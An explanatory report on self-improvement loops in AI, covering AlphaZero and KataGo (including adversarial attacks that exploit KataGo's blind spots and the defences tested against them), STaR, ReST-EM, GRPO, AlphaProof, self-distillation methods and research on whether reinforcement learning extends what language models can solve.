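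A larger network can play worse than a smaller one. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, counted how often each position appeared in AlphaZero's games. A few positions were very common and most were very rare, and the networks were most accurate on the common ones. In Connect Four, the common positions come early in the game, where good judgement matters a lot. In checkers and in Oware, a West African game of sowing and capturing seeds, many different games lead to the same few endings, so some late positions are very common too. Beyond a certain size, networks for these two games became better at the endings, worse at the openings, and weaker overall. Perfect play was not the limit, since Oware players trained with other settings reached higher ratings.

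The set of positions also depends on the player, because the network learns from games that it plays itself. *Reproducing AlphaZero on Tablut* (2026) tracked this in a board game where one side attacks and the other defends. Over 100 rounds of training, the entropy of the policy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probabilities, fell from 3.05 to 1.47. If these figures are in nats, the usual unit, that is a change from choosing evenly among about 21 moves to choosing evenly among about four. Most of this narrowing is expected, since a good player ignores bad moves. But the paper also reports that the defenders got worse after round 75. Their win rate against earlier versions fell from between 70 and 80 per cent to 52 per cent, while the attackers' rose to 86 per cent. The rules may favour the attackers, or the defence may be harder to learn, and we can't tell which from this experiment.

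### Blind spots in KataGo

The clearest evidence that self-play can miss something important comes from KataGo, an open-source Go program trained in the same way as AlphaZero and far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. This adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. During its search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

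The adversary was trained with less than 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. It won 97 per cent of games when KataGo used 4,096 simulations per move, a setting well above human level. It still won 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million simulations per move, which can take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. Yet the adversary loses to amateurs. It beats KataGo by leading it to form a large ring of stones and then capturing them. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99 per cent until shortly before the capture, often until the move before it.

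People can use the trick too. One member of the team, an expert player, studied the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90 per cent of the time without a computer's help. They won even after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage that would let a professional beat practically anyone.

Ordinary self-play is unlikely to find this flaw, because game results correct the network's judgement only in positions that occur. Both sides use the same network, so if it rates a ring of stones as safe, neither side has a reason to attack one. A high Elo rating doesn't reveal the flaw either. Elo assumes that a player who beats strong opponents will also beat weak ones, but here the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary.

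KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions in which such an attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47 per cent of games against the improved network. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. One put KataGo through nine rounds in which an adversary found a new attack and KataGo trained against it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring areas, with a transformer, the type of network used in language models. The ring captures are known as cyclic attacks, and the table gives results for those that the two teams trained against each network.

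| Network under attack | KataGo-style search per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No defence, 2022 | 4,096 simulations | 97% |
| Cyclic positions added to training, May 2023 | 4,096 simulations | 47% |
| The same defence, December 2023 | 4,096 simulations | 65% |
| The same defence, May 2024 | 65,536 simulations | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 simulations | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 simulations | 78% |

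More search helped but didn't solve the problem. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI, the attack on the December 2023 network won only 27 per cent of games at 65,536 simulations. The defended networks were good at stopping any attack they had trained against, but they failed against variations that look minor to a human player, such as a ring of a different size or with different stones inside it. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't legally recapture. Since the transformer failed too, they consider self-play the likely cause, though they haven't ruled out that a deeper network or another design could fix the problem.

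KataGo's lead over people in ordinary play is large but limited. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one after receiving a two-stone handicap. The Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报, in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), valued the handicap at about 17 points of territory and reported that Shin had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and couldn't calculate during Shin's turns. Seoul Shinmun's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026) credits the win to avoiding fights and concentrating on territory, which is sound handicap play and unlike the ring trick. Three games under such uneven conditions can't establish the size of the lead, but they suggest that a strong human with a modest head start can still beat KataGo despite its years of additional training.

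### What games supply

Even these limited successes relied on conditions that few other tasks offer, such as an exact simulator. When AlphaZero considers a move, the rules determine exactly which position follows, so it can examine thousands of possible continuations with very little computation and no errors about what each move does. A company considering a new product, or a doctor considering a treatment, has no exact simulator of the results.

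Games also end with a result that is certain and takes no effort to obtain, even though the network's evaluations may be poor for much of training. In most work, the outcome arrives late, depends on many other things, or is a matter of opinion.

Self-play also provides an opponent of matching strength at every stage. *Learning to Play* describes this as a natural curriculum, in which the examples run from easy to hard. The result of a game between equals carries one bit of information, the same as a fair coin toss. If one side wins 99 per cent of the time, the average falls to about 0.08 bits, so the player learns almost nothing from most games. A new network loses practically every game to KataGo, so Wang and colleagues first trained their adversary against an early, weak version of KataGo and moved it on to stronger ones as it began to win. A language model has no equal opponent to set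 its problems, so its developers must find another source of suitably difficult ones. Self-play also has a drawback, because the opponent shares all of the player's blind spots.

Even under these favourable conditions, the loop changes only the player. Self-play adjusts the network's weights, but not the learning algorithm, the network's design or the hardware, which are all made by people. Changes to those have brought very large gains. KataGo's developers added extra prediction targets, such as which player will end up owning each point on the board, improved the network's structure and designed some of its inputs by hand. Wang and colleagues credit these changes with making KataGo several orders of magnitude more efficient to train than earlier programs of its kind. People also thought of the cyclic training positions and built the transformer version. KataGo could not have done any of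 this itself, because it can only choose where to put the next stone.

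## How is the loop run on language models?

In the simplest search-and-distil loop for a language model, the model attempts each problem many times without building a search tree, a verifier picks out the correct attempts, and training makes the model more likely to produce them on the first try. The attempts differ because the model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and usually picks each one at random according to its policy's probabilities.

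Developers can also build a search tree whose branches are partial solutions. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), a survey of these methods, treats the language model as the policy and a second trained model as the value function. The table matches each part of the loop to its counterpart in AlphaZero.

| Part of the loop | AlphaZero | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Move | A legal move | A token, a line of reasoning or a step in a formal proof |
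| Policy | The network's probabilities for each move | The model's probabilities for each next token |
| Value | The network's estimate of the result | Often missing, otherwise a trained model that scores partial solutions |
| Search | 800 simulations in a tree | Many complete solutions, or a tree of partial ones |
| Verifier | The rules of the game | An answer key, a test suite, a proof checker or another model |
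| Distillation | Training on visit shares and results | Training on the solutions that passed |

In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) call such a process self-improvement if it runs without continuing human correction and each round builds on the one before. They allow outside verifiers and teachers, as long as the loop is automatic.

### One problem over several rounds

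Suppose a model solves a problem with probability 0.05 on each attempt. Sixteen independent attempts all fail with probability 0.95¹⁶, or 0.44, so at least one succeeds with probability 0.56. If a verifier can recognise the correct attempt, search raises the chance of success from 0.05 to 0.56.

Suppose training captures the whole gain, so that a single attempt succeeds with probability 0.56. In the next round, the chance that all 16 attempts fail is about two in a million. Once training captures that gain too, the model solves the problem practically every time, so search no longer does better than the model alone and more training on the problem adds nothing. AlphaZero could keep learning from Go for millions of games, but a single maths problem can stop being useful after two rounds, so the loop needs a supply of harder ones.

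A problem with a starting probability of 0.001 would take a little longer, with the probability rising to 0.016, then 0.23, then 0.98. A problem that the model never solves would stay at zero.

Real training closes only part of the gap. If it closed 60 per cent each round, the probability would rise from 0.05 to 0.36, then 0.74, then 0.90. These figures are averages, but out of 100 problems that start at 0.05, about 44 would produce no correct attempt in the first round and so give the model nothing to train on. The model would improve on those only if what it learned from the other 56 carried over.

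Some methods also learn from failed attempts. SOAR, described in *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis*, writes programs to solve the visual puzzles of the ARC-AGI benchmark. A program that fails its own puzzle is still a correct solution to a different puzzle, one whose answers are the program's outputs, so SOAR can use it as a training example. By alternating this training with further search, SOAR solved 52 per cent of the public test set.

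### From iterated amplification to filtered samples

An early proposal to run the loop on general questions came from AI safety research. Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, was looking for a way to train systems on tasks too complicated for a person to judge. In *Supervising Strong Learners by Amplifying Weak Experts* (2018), Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed iterated amplification:

1. A person breaks a hard question into easier ones.
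2. Copies of the current model answer those, and the person combines the answers.
3. Training teaches the model to give the combined answer directly.
4. The person repeats the process with the improved model, and can now tackle harder questions.

The person and the copies together serve as the search step. The hope for alignment was that this team would always understand more than the single model it was training, and so could keep supervising it. Iterated amplification has no outside verifier, so its results depend on how well the person divides the question, and an error in one round can pass into the next. Christiano and colleagues tested it on small algorithmic tasks, such as finding the shortest path through a network, with a program in place of the person. The model learned the tasks, but the tests couldn't show whether people can divide up harder and vaguer questions.

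STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner) used an answer key instead. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave a model a few worked examples and had it write out its reasoning for thousands of questions. They kept the reasoning that led to correct answers. Where the model was wrong, they showed it the correct answer and asked for reasoning that led there. *dOPSD* (2026) gives the rationale that "explaining a known answer is easier than producing one". They then trained the model on both sets of reasoning, without the hints, and used the trained model to generate the next set. Each round of training restarted from the original weights, so only the examples accumulated.

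On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, a model with 6 billion weights scored 72.5 per cent when trained with STaR, compared with 60.0 per cent when trained to give answers without reasoning. But checking against an answer key tests only the final answer, and with five options per question, bad reasoning leads to the right one by luck about one time in five.

ReST-EM, from Google DeepMind, dropped the hints and sampled many solutions instead. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) sampled 32 solutions for each maths problem and 64 for each programming problem, kept at most ten correct ones per problem, trained the original model on them and repeated the process. Further rounds kept helping in maths, but in programming most of the gain came in the first round, and more rounds made the model worse on unseen problems.

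### Why trees are harder to grow in language

STaR and ReST-EM check a solution only after it is finished, while AlphaZero's search compares moves along the way. That kind of search is hard to apply to language models because they have far more options at each step. Go offers at most 362 moves per turn, so there are at most about 131,000 two-move sequences. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10 billion two-token continuations, and a solution may run to thousands of tokens.

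Many of the choices also don't change the meaning. A tree that branches on every token will split between "but", "however" and "yet", and then explore the same argument three times. This makes visit counts less informative than they are in Go, where 100 visits to a move mean that the search has examined its consequences 100 times. A search over language may divide those visits among several phrasings of one idea and treat each as little explored. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (2026) proposes learned counts that related branches share.

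The other difficulty is estimating the value of a partial solution. AlphaZero learns to evaluate positions from millions of finished games that all follow the same rules. A model trained to score half a page of algebra can easily misjudge whether it is one line from the answer or contains a fatal sign error.

*Toward Self-Improvement of LLMs via Imagination, Searching, and Criticizing* (Tian, Peng and colleagues, 2024) describes AlphaLLM, a system meant to deal with all of this. Each branch in its search tree is a chunk of text, from a few tokens to several sentences. The search merges chunks that are nearly the same and tries more alternatives where their estimated values differ most. One model estimates the chance of eventual success, another judges the latest step, and a third judges complete solutions. The system writes new problems from old ones, searches for solutions, discards those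 with low scores and trains on the best from each tree.

| Test | Model alone, before | With search, before | Model alone, after | With search, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths, two rounds) | 57.8% | 88.9% | 73.7% | 92.0% |
| MATH (competition maths, one round) | 20.7% | 48.7% | 23.6% | 51.0% |

Search greatly improved scores, but the model absorbed only about half of the gain on GSM8K and a tenth on MATH. Even the GSM8K figure overstates the loop's benefit, since ordinary training on 7,500 human solutions gave 69.3 per cent. On MATH, the search could also use mathematical software to check its work, which the model alone couldn't do. The next search started from a stronger model, but scores with search rose by only two or three points.

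Search can itself produce a better value model. In *Language Models can Self-Improve at State-Value Estimation for Better Search*, Mendes and Ritter (2025) had a small model score pages on a simulated shopping site. For each page, they took the highest score the model gave to any page one click away, and trained the model to predict and explain that score. They didn't use the true results of the tasks. The share of 500 shopping tasks completed rose from 26.4 to 36.6 per cent, but further rounds brought no more improvement, because the model couldn't predict the site more than one step ahead.

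More search can even reduce accuracy. *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (2026) found that with AlphaZero-style search, accuracy on two sets of maths problems fell beyond a moderate number of simulations. The rule for choosing moves caused the drop. Replacing it with the Gumbel method, which Danihelka and colleagues developed for board games, made accuracy rise with more search again, without changing the model.

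DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that tree search had not worked well for its language models. It had limited the branches at each point, which left the search stuck with mediocre solutions, and found a good value model hard to train. Ayush Tambde relays another explanation, that DeepSeek used an older exploration bonus based only on visit counts. AlphaZero's bonus also includes the network's probability for the move, which matters more when there are too many moves to try them all.

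*Tree Search Distillation for Language Models Using PPO* (Tambde, posting as at2005, 2026) tested AlphaZero's version of the loop on Countdown, a task in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. A model with 1.5 billion weights searched over whole steps of reasoning, and an added output estimated the value. PPO, a training method that limits how far each update can move the policy, then distilled the search results into the model.

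According to *PPO를 활용한 언어 모델의 Tree Search Distillation*, a Korean summary of the experiment, the trained model solved 11.3 per cent of problems without searching, up from 3.1 per cent. Training on the best of several independent samples gave 7.7 per cent, and CISPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, 8.4 per cent. Tambde had first tried GSM8K, where tree search made little difference. Countdown suits tree search better because trying combinations helps solve it. The comparison also favours tree search because, as Tambde acknowledges, it used more computation to produce each training example.

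### Reinforcement learning without a tree

DeepSeek had far more success with a method that has neither a tree nor a value model. It trained a model called R1-Zero on maths, programming and logic problems whose answers a program could check, an approach known as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For each problem, the model writes a group of 16 solutions. Leaving aside a small reward for correct formatting, each solution earns a reward r of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), turns each reward into an advantage:

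A = (r − the group's average reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards

If one solution in 16 is correct, the average is 0.0625 and the standard deviation 0.242. The correct solution has an advantage of 3.87, and each wrong one has −0.26. If eight are correct, the advantages are 1 and −1. Training adjusts the weights to increase this quantity, averaged over the solutions:

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

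Here ρ is the probability of the text under the new weights divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The update makes text from correct solutions more likely and text from wrong ones less likely. The clip function keeps ρ within a small distance ε of 1, so moving the probabilities further in a single update doesn't improve the objective. DeepSeek added a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model.

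This is close to ReST-EM. If correct solutions had a weight of 1 and wrong ones a weight of 0, the first step of the update would be the same as training on the correct solutions alone. GRPO also pushes the model away from wrong solutions and gives more weight to rare successes. It generates fresh solutions after each small update, so the search always uses a recent model. When all 16 solutions are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem, as eventually happened in the example.

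Without a search tree, the model gets a less detailed training signal from each solution. AlphaZero's search gives every position its own target. GRPO instead gives every token in a solution the same advantage, as Li, Yavuz and Joty (2026) point out in *RISE*. When a correct solution includes a mistake and then recovers, GRPO reinforces the mistake too, and only averaging over many solutions can correct for this.

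R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school competition, rose during training from about 16 per cent to more than 70. Its solutions also became much longer, and the model began to check its work and go back to try other approaches. It was now doing some of the search within a single attempt, without needing an outside program to manage it.

DeepSeek also used the plain loop to train its final R1 model. It sampled many solutions from a version trained by reinforcement learning, kept about 600,000 good ones, and trained its base model on these and 200,000 other examples. It then ran a last phase of reinforcement learning.

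### AlphaProof, the closest heir of AlphaZero

A full tree search works best where a computer can check each step, as it can in formal mathematics. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Lean's core program accepts a proof only if every step is valid.

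Lean has the same role as the rules in chess. The position is a list of what the proof has established and what remains to be shown. A move is a tactic, a short command such as "simplify this expression". Lean either rejects the tactic or carries it out and returns the new position. A network with 3 billion weights takes the position as input, proposes tactics and estimates how many steps remain.

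AlphaProof chooses which branch to explore with AlphaZero's rule, but its search differs in several ways:

- A tactic can be any string of text, so the program can't list every move. It samples a few from the network and samples more at positions the search visits often. It throws away invalid tactics and merges those that lead to the same position.
- A tactic may split the goal into parts that all need proof. The search then concentrates on the part that looks hardest, because the proof fails if any part does.
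- AlphaZero has to commit to a move before its opponent replies. AlphaProof has no opponent, so it keeps one tree for the entire attempt and can return to any branch.

Before the loop began, AlphaProof's network learned from about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, and then from 300,000 steps in human-written Lean proofs. The loop also needed problems, which self-play can't supply in mathematics, so a language model translated about 1 million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements. Many translations were wrong, but a false statement is still useful because AlphaProof can practise disproving it.

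During the main training, a scheduling program chooses statements for AlphaProof to prove or disprove. It favours statements that AlphaProof solves some of the time over those it always or never solves, and allows more search on a statement after each failure. The network learns only from successful searches, by predicting the tactics in the proof and the number of steps left at each point. AlphaProof therefore learns from finished proofs, as ReST-EM learns from correct solutions, rather than from visit shares, as AlphaZero does.

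This phase took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to 4,000 chips running for 20 days, and translating the problems took another 100,000. By the end, the network needed much less search. The final version solved about 30 per cent of past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) with only 300 simulations each, while early versions couldn't reach that level even with vastly more simulations. These results exclude geometry, which AlphaProof didn't attempt.

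For the hardest problems, AlphaProof runs the loop again during the attempt. A language model writes hundreds of thousands of variants of the target problem, including simpler cases, generalisations and possible intermediate steps. A copy of the network then trains on the variants and the target, with Lean still checking the proofs. Solving easy variants can teach the network techniques it needs for harder ones, and eventually for the target.

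| Computation per problem | Past IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The Putnam is a competition for university students. Searching 360 times as long raised the share of problems solved by about 11 percentage points on each set. Training on variants for 50 TPU-days used 100 times as much computation as the longer search and added 10 points on the IMO problems and 6 on the Putnam. Hubert and colleagues don't report results for search alone with 50 TPU-days, so we can't tell from the table how much of the later gain comes from learning and how much from extra computation.

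At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. It trained for two to three days on variants of each problem it solved. People had translated the problems into Lean. Where a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, a language model proposed hundreds of candidate answers and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of them. Another DeepMind system solved the geometry problem, and the combined score of 28 out of 42 was one point short of a gold medal. A year later, *Aristotle* (2025) reported a gold-medal-level result with a system that combines Lean proof search with reasoning in ordinary language.

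### New teachers in 2026

Few subjects have a checker as good as Lean, and a single reward for a long solution carries little information. Much of the work in 2026 tries to get more information from each attempt by having the model teach itself token by token.

In the standard version, described in *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (2026), a frozen copy of the model acts as the teacher. The student sees only the problem and writes a solution. The teacher also sees a verified answer, and at each point in the student's text it gives probabilities for the next token, which the student learns to match. The extra information takes the place of search because it makes the same network a better judge. The method's benefit in maths is uncertain. When Li and colleagues combined this kind of teacher with GRPO on a model with 8 billion weights, the average maths score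 fell from 60.0 to 55.9 per cent. *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information* (2026) argues that the solution shown to the teacher need not be verified.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) at Apple removed both the teacher and the verifier in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*. They had the model write one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems, then trained it on those solutions without checking whether they were right. Qwen3-30B-Instruct's score on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of recent programming problems, rose from 42.4 to 55.3 per cent.

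The improvement comes from how Zhang and colleagues sampled. They adjusted the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choices more or less varied, and excluded the least likely tokens at each step. They distinguish two kinds of position in a program. At a "fork", such as the choice of algorithm, several continuations are good and variety helps. At a "lock", such as the name of a variable already in use, only one token is right, but thousands of wrong ones each keep a tiny probability, and these add up. If a program has 200 locks and the model gets each wrong with probability 0.002, it gets them all right 67 per cent of the time. Halving the probability of error at each lock raises that to 82 per cent.

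Training on the trimmed samples lowers the risk at locks while keeping the variety at forks. No single temperature can do both, and the untrained model reached only 43.5 per cent at its best setting. The share of hard problems solved at least once in five attempts rose from 31.1 to 54.1 per cent, so training hadn't just narrowed the model's output to one solution per problem. All six models in the study improved, but the two Qwen models that already reasoned at length before answering gained only 2.1 and 3.3 points. The method seems to remove a particular kind of careless error, so it can't keep producing gains once those errors are gone.

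RISE, from Li and colleagues at Salesforce, keeps the verifier and builds a teacher from the model's own progress. Each round begins with a GRPO update. RISE then extends the change a little further in the same direction:

log(teacher) = log(old) + β × (log(new) − log(old)) + a constant

The terms are the probabilities of each token, and the constant makes the teacher's probabilities add up to 1. With β at 1.2, if GRPO raises one of two possible tokens from 0.20 to 0.30, the teacher gives it about 0.32. The model learns to match the teacher at every token, and the next GRPO update provides the direction for a new teacher. A second version extends the change in the model's weights instead of the change in its token probabilities.

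| Model | Maths average before training | GRPO | Best RISE version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 43.2% | 60.0% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 31.3% | 45.4% | 50.2% |
| OLMo3-7B | 27.7% | 47.6% | 56.4% |

RISE needs no additional sampling but takes 1.3 to 1.6 times as long to train. Distillation is essential to the gain. When Li and colleagues used the extended weights directly as the next model, the 8-billion-weight model scored 60.3 per cent, about the same as with GRPO alone.

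Li and colleagues call RISE recursive, but they designed it to amplify the model's accumulated change less as training proceeds. Doubling that change raised the smallest model's AIME score by 7.3 points after 50 steps of GRPO but lowered it by 15 points after 100 steps. RISE therefore reduces β, the multiplier on the change, to 1 over the course of training, at which point the teacher is the same as the model.

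They also tried RISE without the GRPO phase, so that each round extended whatever change the previous distillation had made. Within 60 steps the score on a standard set of maths problems fell to 2.4 per cent, and the model was writing until it hit the length limit. Apple's method worked without a verifier because it sampled from a frozen model and trained only once. Each round of RISE amplified the changes from the round before, including the errors when answers weren't checked.

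## Does distilling search add new abilities or make old ones cheaper?

Researchers disagree about what a language model gains from training on its own best answers. Some argue that training only makes the model more likely to give answers it could already give, which saves computation but does not extend what the model can do. Others argue that each round starts from a stronger model, so repeated rounds can produce answers that the original model could not.

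"Out of reach" needs a definition, because a language model gives every possible text some probability, however small. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that even choosing tokens at random would eventually produce a correct solution. Researchers therefore limit the model to k attempts per problem and measure pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one attempt is correct. Pass@1 measures how well a model does on a single try, while pass@256 is a rough measure of what it can do at all.

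### A one-in-a-million answer

Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of solving a problem on each attempt. It needs about 693,000 attempts for an even chance of at least one success, because 0.999999^693,000 is about one half. A training run that samples 16 solutions at a time would produce a correct one about once every 62,500 times it reached the problem, so the loop would have practically nothing to distil.

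Now suppose the solution consists of three steps, and the model gets each one right one time in 100, so it solves the whole problem one time in a million. The loop doesn't have to find the full solution at those odds, because it can first train on easier problems that need only one of the steps. With 256 attempts at such a problem, the model has a 92 per cent chance of at least one success. If training on these problems raises the probability of each step to one in ten, the model finds the full solution one time in a thousand, and 693 attempts give it an even chance. If another round raises each step to one in two, it solves the whole problem one time in eight.

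This works only if suitable easier problems exist, a verifier can score them, and the model can combine the steps it has learned. If a solution depends on one unlikely idea and has no easier version to practise on, finding it still takes 693,000 attempts.

### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, studied loops in which a model grades its own answers. They define the generation-verification gap as the improvement that comes from filtering or reweighting a model's answers by a verifier's grades:

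gap = average score after filtering − average score before filtering

Suppose a model answers a question correctly half the time, and its grading passes 80 per cent of the right answers and 40 per cent of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, 40 right and 20 wrong ones pass. The filtered answers are therefore 67 per cent correct, a gap of 17 points over the model's original accuracy. Training on them can add about that much, minus whatever the model fails to absorb. If the grading passed right and wrong answers equally often, the gap would be zero.

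Song and colleagues found almost no gap on trivia questions, where checking an answer takes the same knowledge as giving it. On small sudoku puzzles, only the largest models had a substantial gap. Filtering raised the accuracy of a 72-billion-weight model from 8.8 to 25.8 per cent, but smaller models couldn't check a finished grid well enough to benefit. On maths problems, larger models had a bigger gap relative to their remaining room for improvement when the more reliable grading methods were used.

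They then ran the loop repeatedly on school maths, using four models with 7 to 72 billion weights. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, about as quickly for the large models as for the small ones. Pass@k rose for small k but fell for large k. Song and colleagues suggest that the models had settled on wrong answers to some questions. This would explain the stall, because even a perfect verifier can't select a correct answer if the model gives the same wrong one every time.

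### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) make the sceptical view precise in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*. They define sharpening as any process that shifts a model towards the responses it scores most highly. In the version they analyse, the score is the probability the model gives to the whole response, so a fully sharpened model always gives its most likely response.

A model's most likely response can be hard to find. Suppose a model begins with A 60 per cent of the time and with B 40 per cent. Ten continuations are equally likely after A, so each complete response has a probability of 0.06. After B, one continuation has a 90 per cent chance, so that complete response has a probability of 0.36. Taking the most likely option at each step leads to A and misses the most likely response. With thousands of steps, finding that response can take too much computation to be practical,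 even though the model can easily calculate the probability of any response it is given. Sharpening does this work once, during training, so that the model can then produce the result with little computation, but it adds no information that the model didn't already contain.

Huang and colleagues also worked out how many samples sharpening needs. Their coverage coefficient is the average, over all prompts, of 1 divided by the original model's probability for its best response. If that probability is always one in 1,000, the coefficient is 1,000. In the worst case, the number of samples must grow at least in proportion to the coefficient, and simply training on the best of many samples comes close to this minimum. For a one-in-a-million response, the number of samples needed is therefore discouragingly large, as in the arithmetic above.

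However, the limit applies only to methods that draw all their samples from the original model. Huang and colleagues show that reinforcement learning can avoid it by sampling from the model as it improves and deliberately exploring unfamiliar responses, if the set of possible models has a suitable structure. This corresponds mathematically to learning the three steps in earlier rounds. An outside verifier, such as an answer key or proof checker, also changes the problem because it supplies information that the model's own ratings may lack.

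### Trained models win at first, then lose

Yue and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards extends what models can solve. They compared trained models with their base models on maths, programming and image-based problems, giving each model up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one set of maths problems, a base model with 32 billion weights scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts.

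They also followed a 7-billion-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, through training with GRPO on difficult competition maths.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

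Training can raise a model's average accuracy while reducing the number of problems it can solve given many attempts. Suppose a model solves one problem in 30 per cent of attempts and another in 2 per cent. With 256 attempts at each, it will almost certainly solve both. If training raises the first rate to 90 per cent and cuts the second to zero, average accuracy rises from 16 to 45 per cent, but the model can now solve only the first problem.

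The base models could also solve most of the problems that the trained models solved. Of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, a base model solved 23 and its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. Yue and colleagues also found that the base model gave fairly high probabilities to the trained model's solutions, though they checked this on only two problems.

By contrast, training a model of the same size on solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 improved its results at every number of attempts. The small model therefore had the capacity to learn more than it had from its own samples.

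One objection is that pass@k can count lucky guesses as successes. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64 per cent of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes counting an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct, and argues that reinforcement learning encourages correct reasoning. Yue and colleagues had anticipated the problem and read the solutions to the hardest AIME questions that the models got right. Leaving out one unclear case, the base model had at least one sound solution for five of six questions, and the trained model for four of six. Guessing may inflate the maths scores, but it can't explain why the base models also caught up in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests.

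### Tasks the base model can't do

The strongest replies use tasks that models haven't already practised. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) report that ProRL, a 2025 project that ran reinforcement learning for longer than usual, extended what a model could solve on letter puzzles where the base model did poorly. Their own experiment is easier to interpret because its puzzles use a new notation, so no model could have seen the solutions. They are programming puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game about sorting robots by the colours on their tapes.

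A model with 4 billion weights solved none of the 100 test puzzles in one family, even with 128 attempts at each. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only complete solutions failed because every attempt scored zero, so the model had nothing to learn from. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test that a program passed. This moved the model towards useful attempts, but progress soon stalled with almost no complete solutions. When they went back to rewarding only complete solutions, the success rate stayed below 1 per cent for about 450 more training steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100 per cent.

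The base model failed at least 12,800 times without a success, so its average success rate was probably below about one in 4,000. For practical purposes, a model that goes from there to near-certain success has gained a new ability. But partial credit gave the model a way to improve before it had solved anything, just as the easier problems do in the three-step example. In separate tests, Sun and colleagues trained models to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. Those skills carried over to harder versions and to combinations of familiar parts, but much less well to problems that needed a different kind of strategy.

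Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, explain why the two groups of experiments disagree. The main uncertainty about ordinary language models is what they saw in pre-training, the first phase, in which they learn from huge amounts of text. They removed this uncertainty by pre-training small models from scratch on artificial word problems that needed 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on problems of various lengths, and counted a solution as correct only if every step was right.

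On problems with 2 to 10 operations, training raised pass@1 but never pass@128, which matches Yue and colleagues' result. On longer problems, training raised pass@128 by up to 42 per cent when the practice problems were just beyond the familiar range, at 11 to 14 operations. This practice also helped with problems of 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. Practice problems that were too easy or too hard helped much less. The model also needed some exposure in pre-training. When the word problems used an unfamiliar setting, reinforcement learning failed if that setting had made up 0.1 per cent or less of the pre-training data, but worked well at 1 per cent.

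### Can models learn to combine skills?

The three-step example assumes that a model can combine steps it learned separately, and experiments have given conflicting results about when this happens. *OMEGA* (2025) took pairs of maths skills and trained models on each skill separately. The models often scored above 69 per cent on each skill, but the gains didn't reliably carry over to problems that needed both. On problems that required a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most cases.

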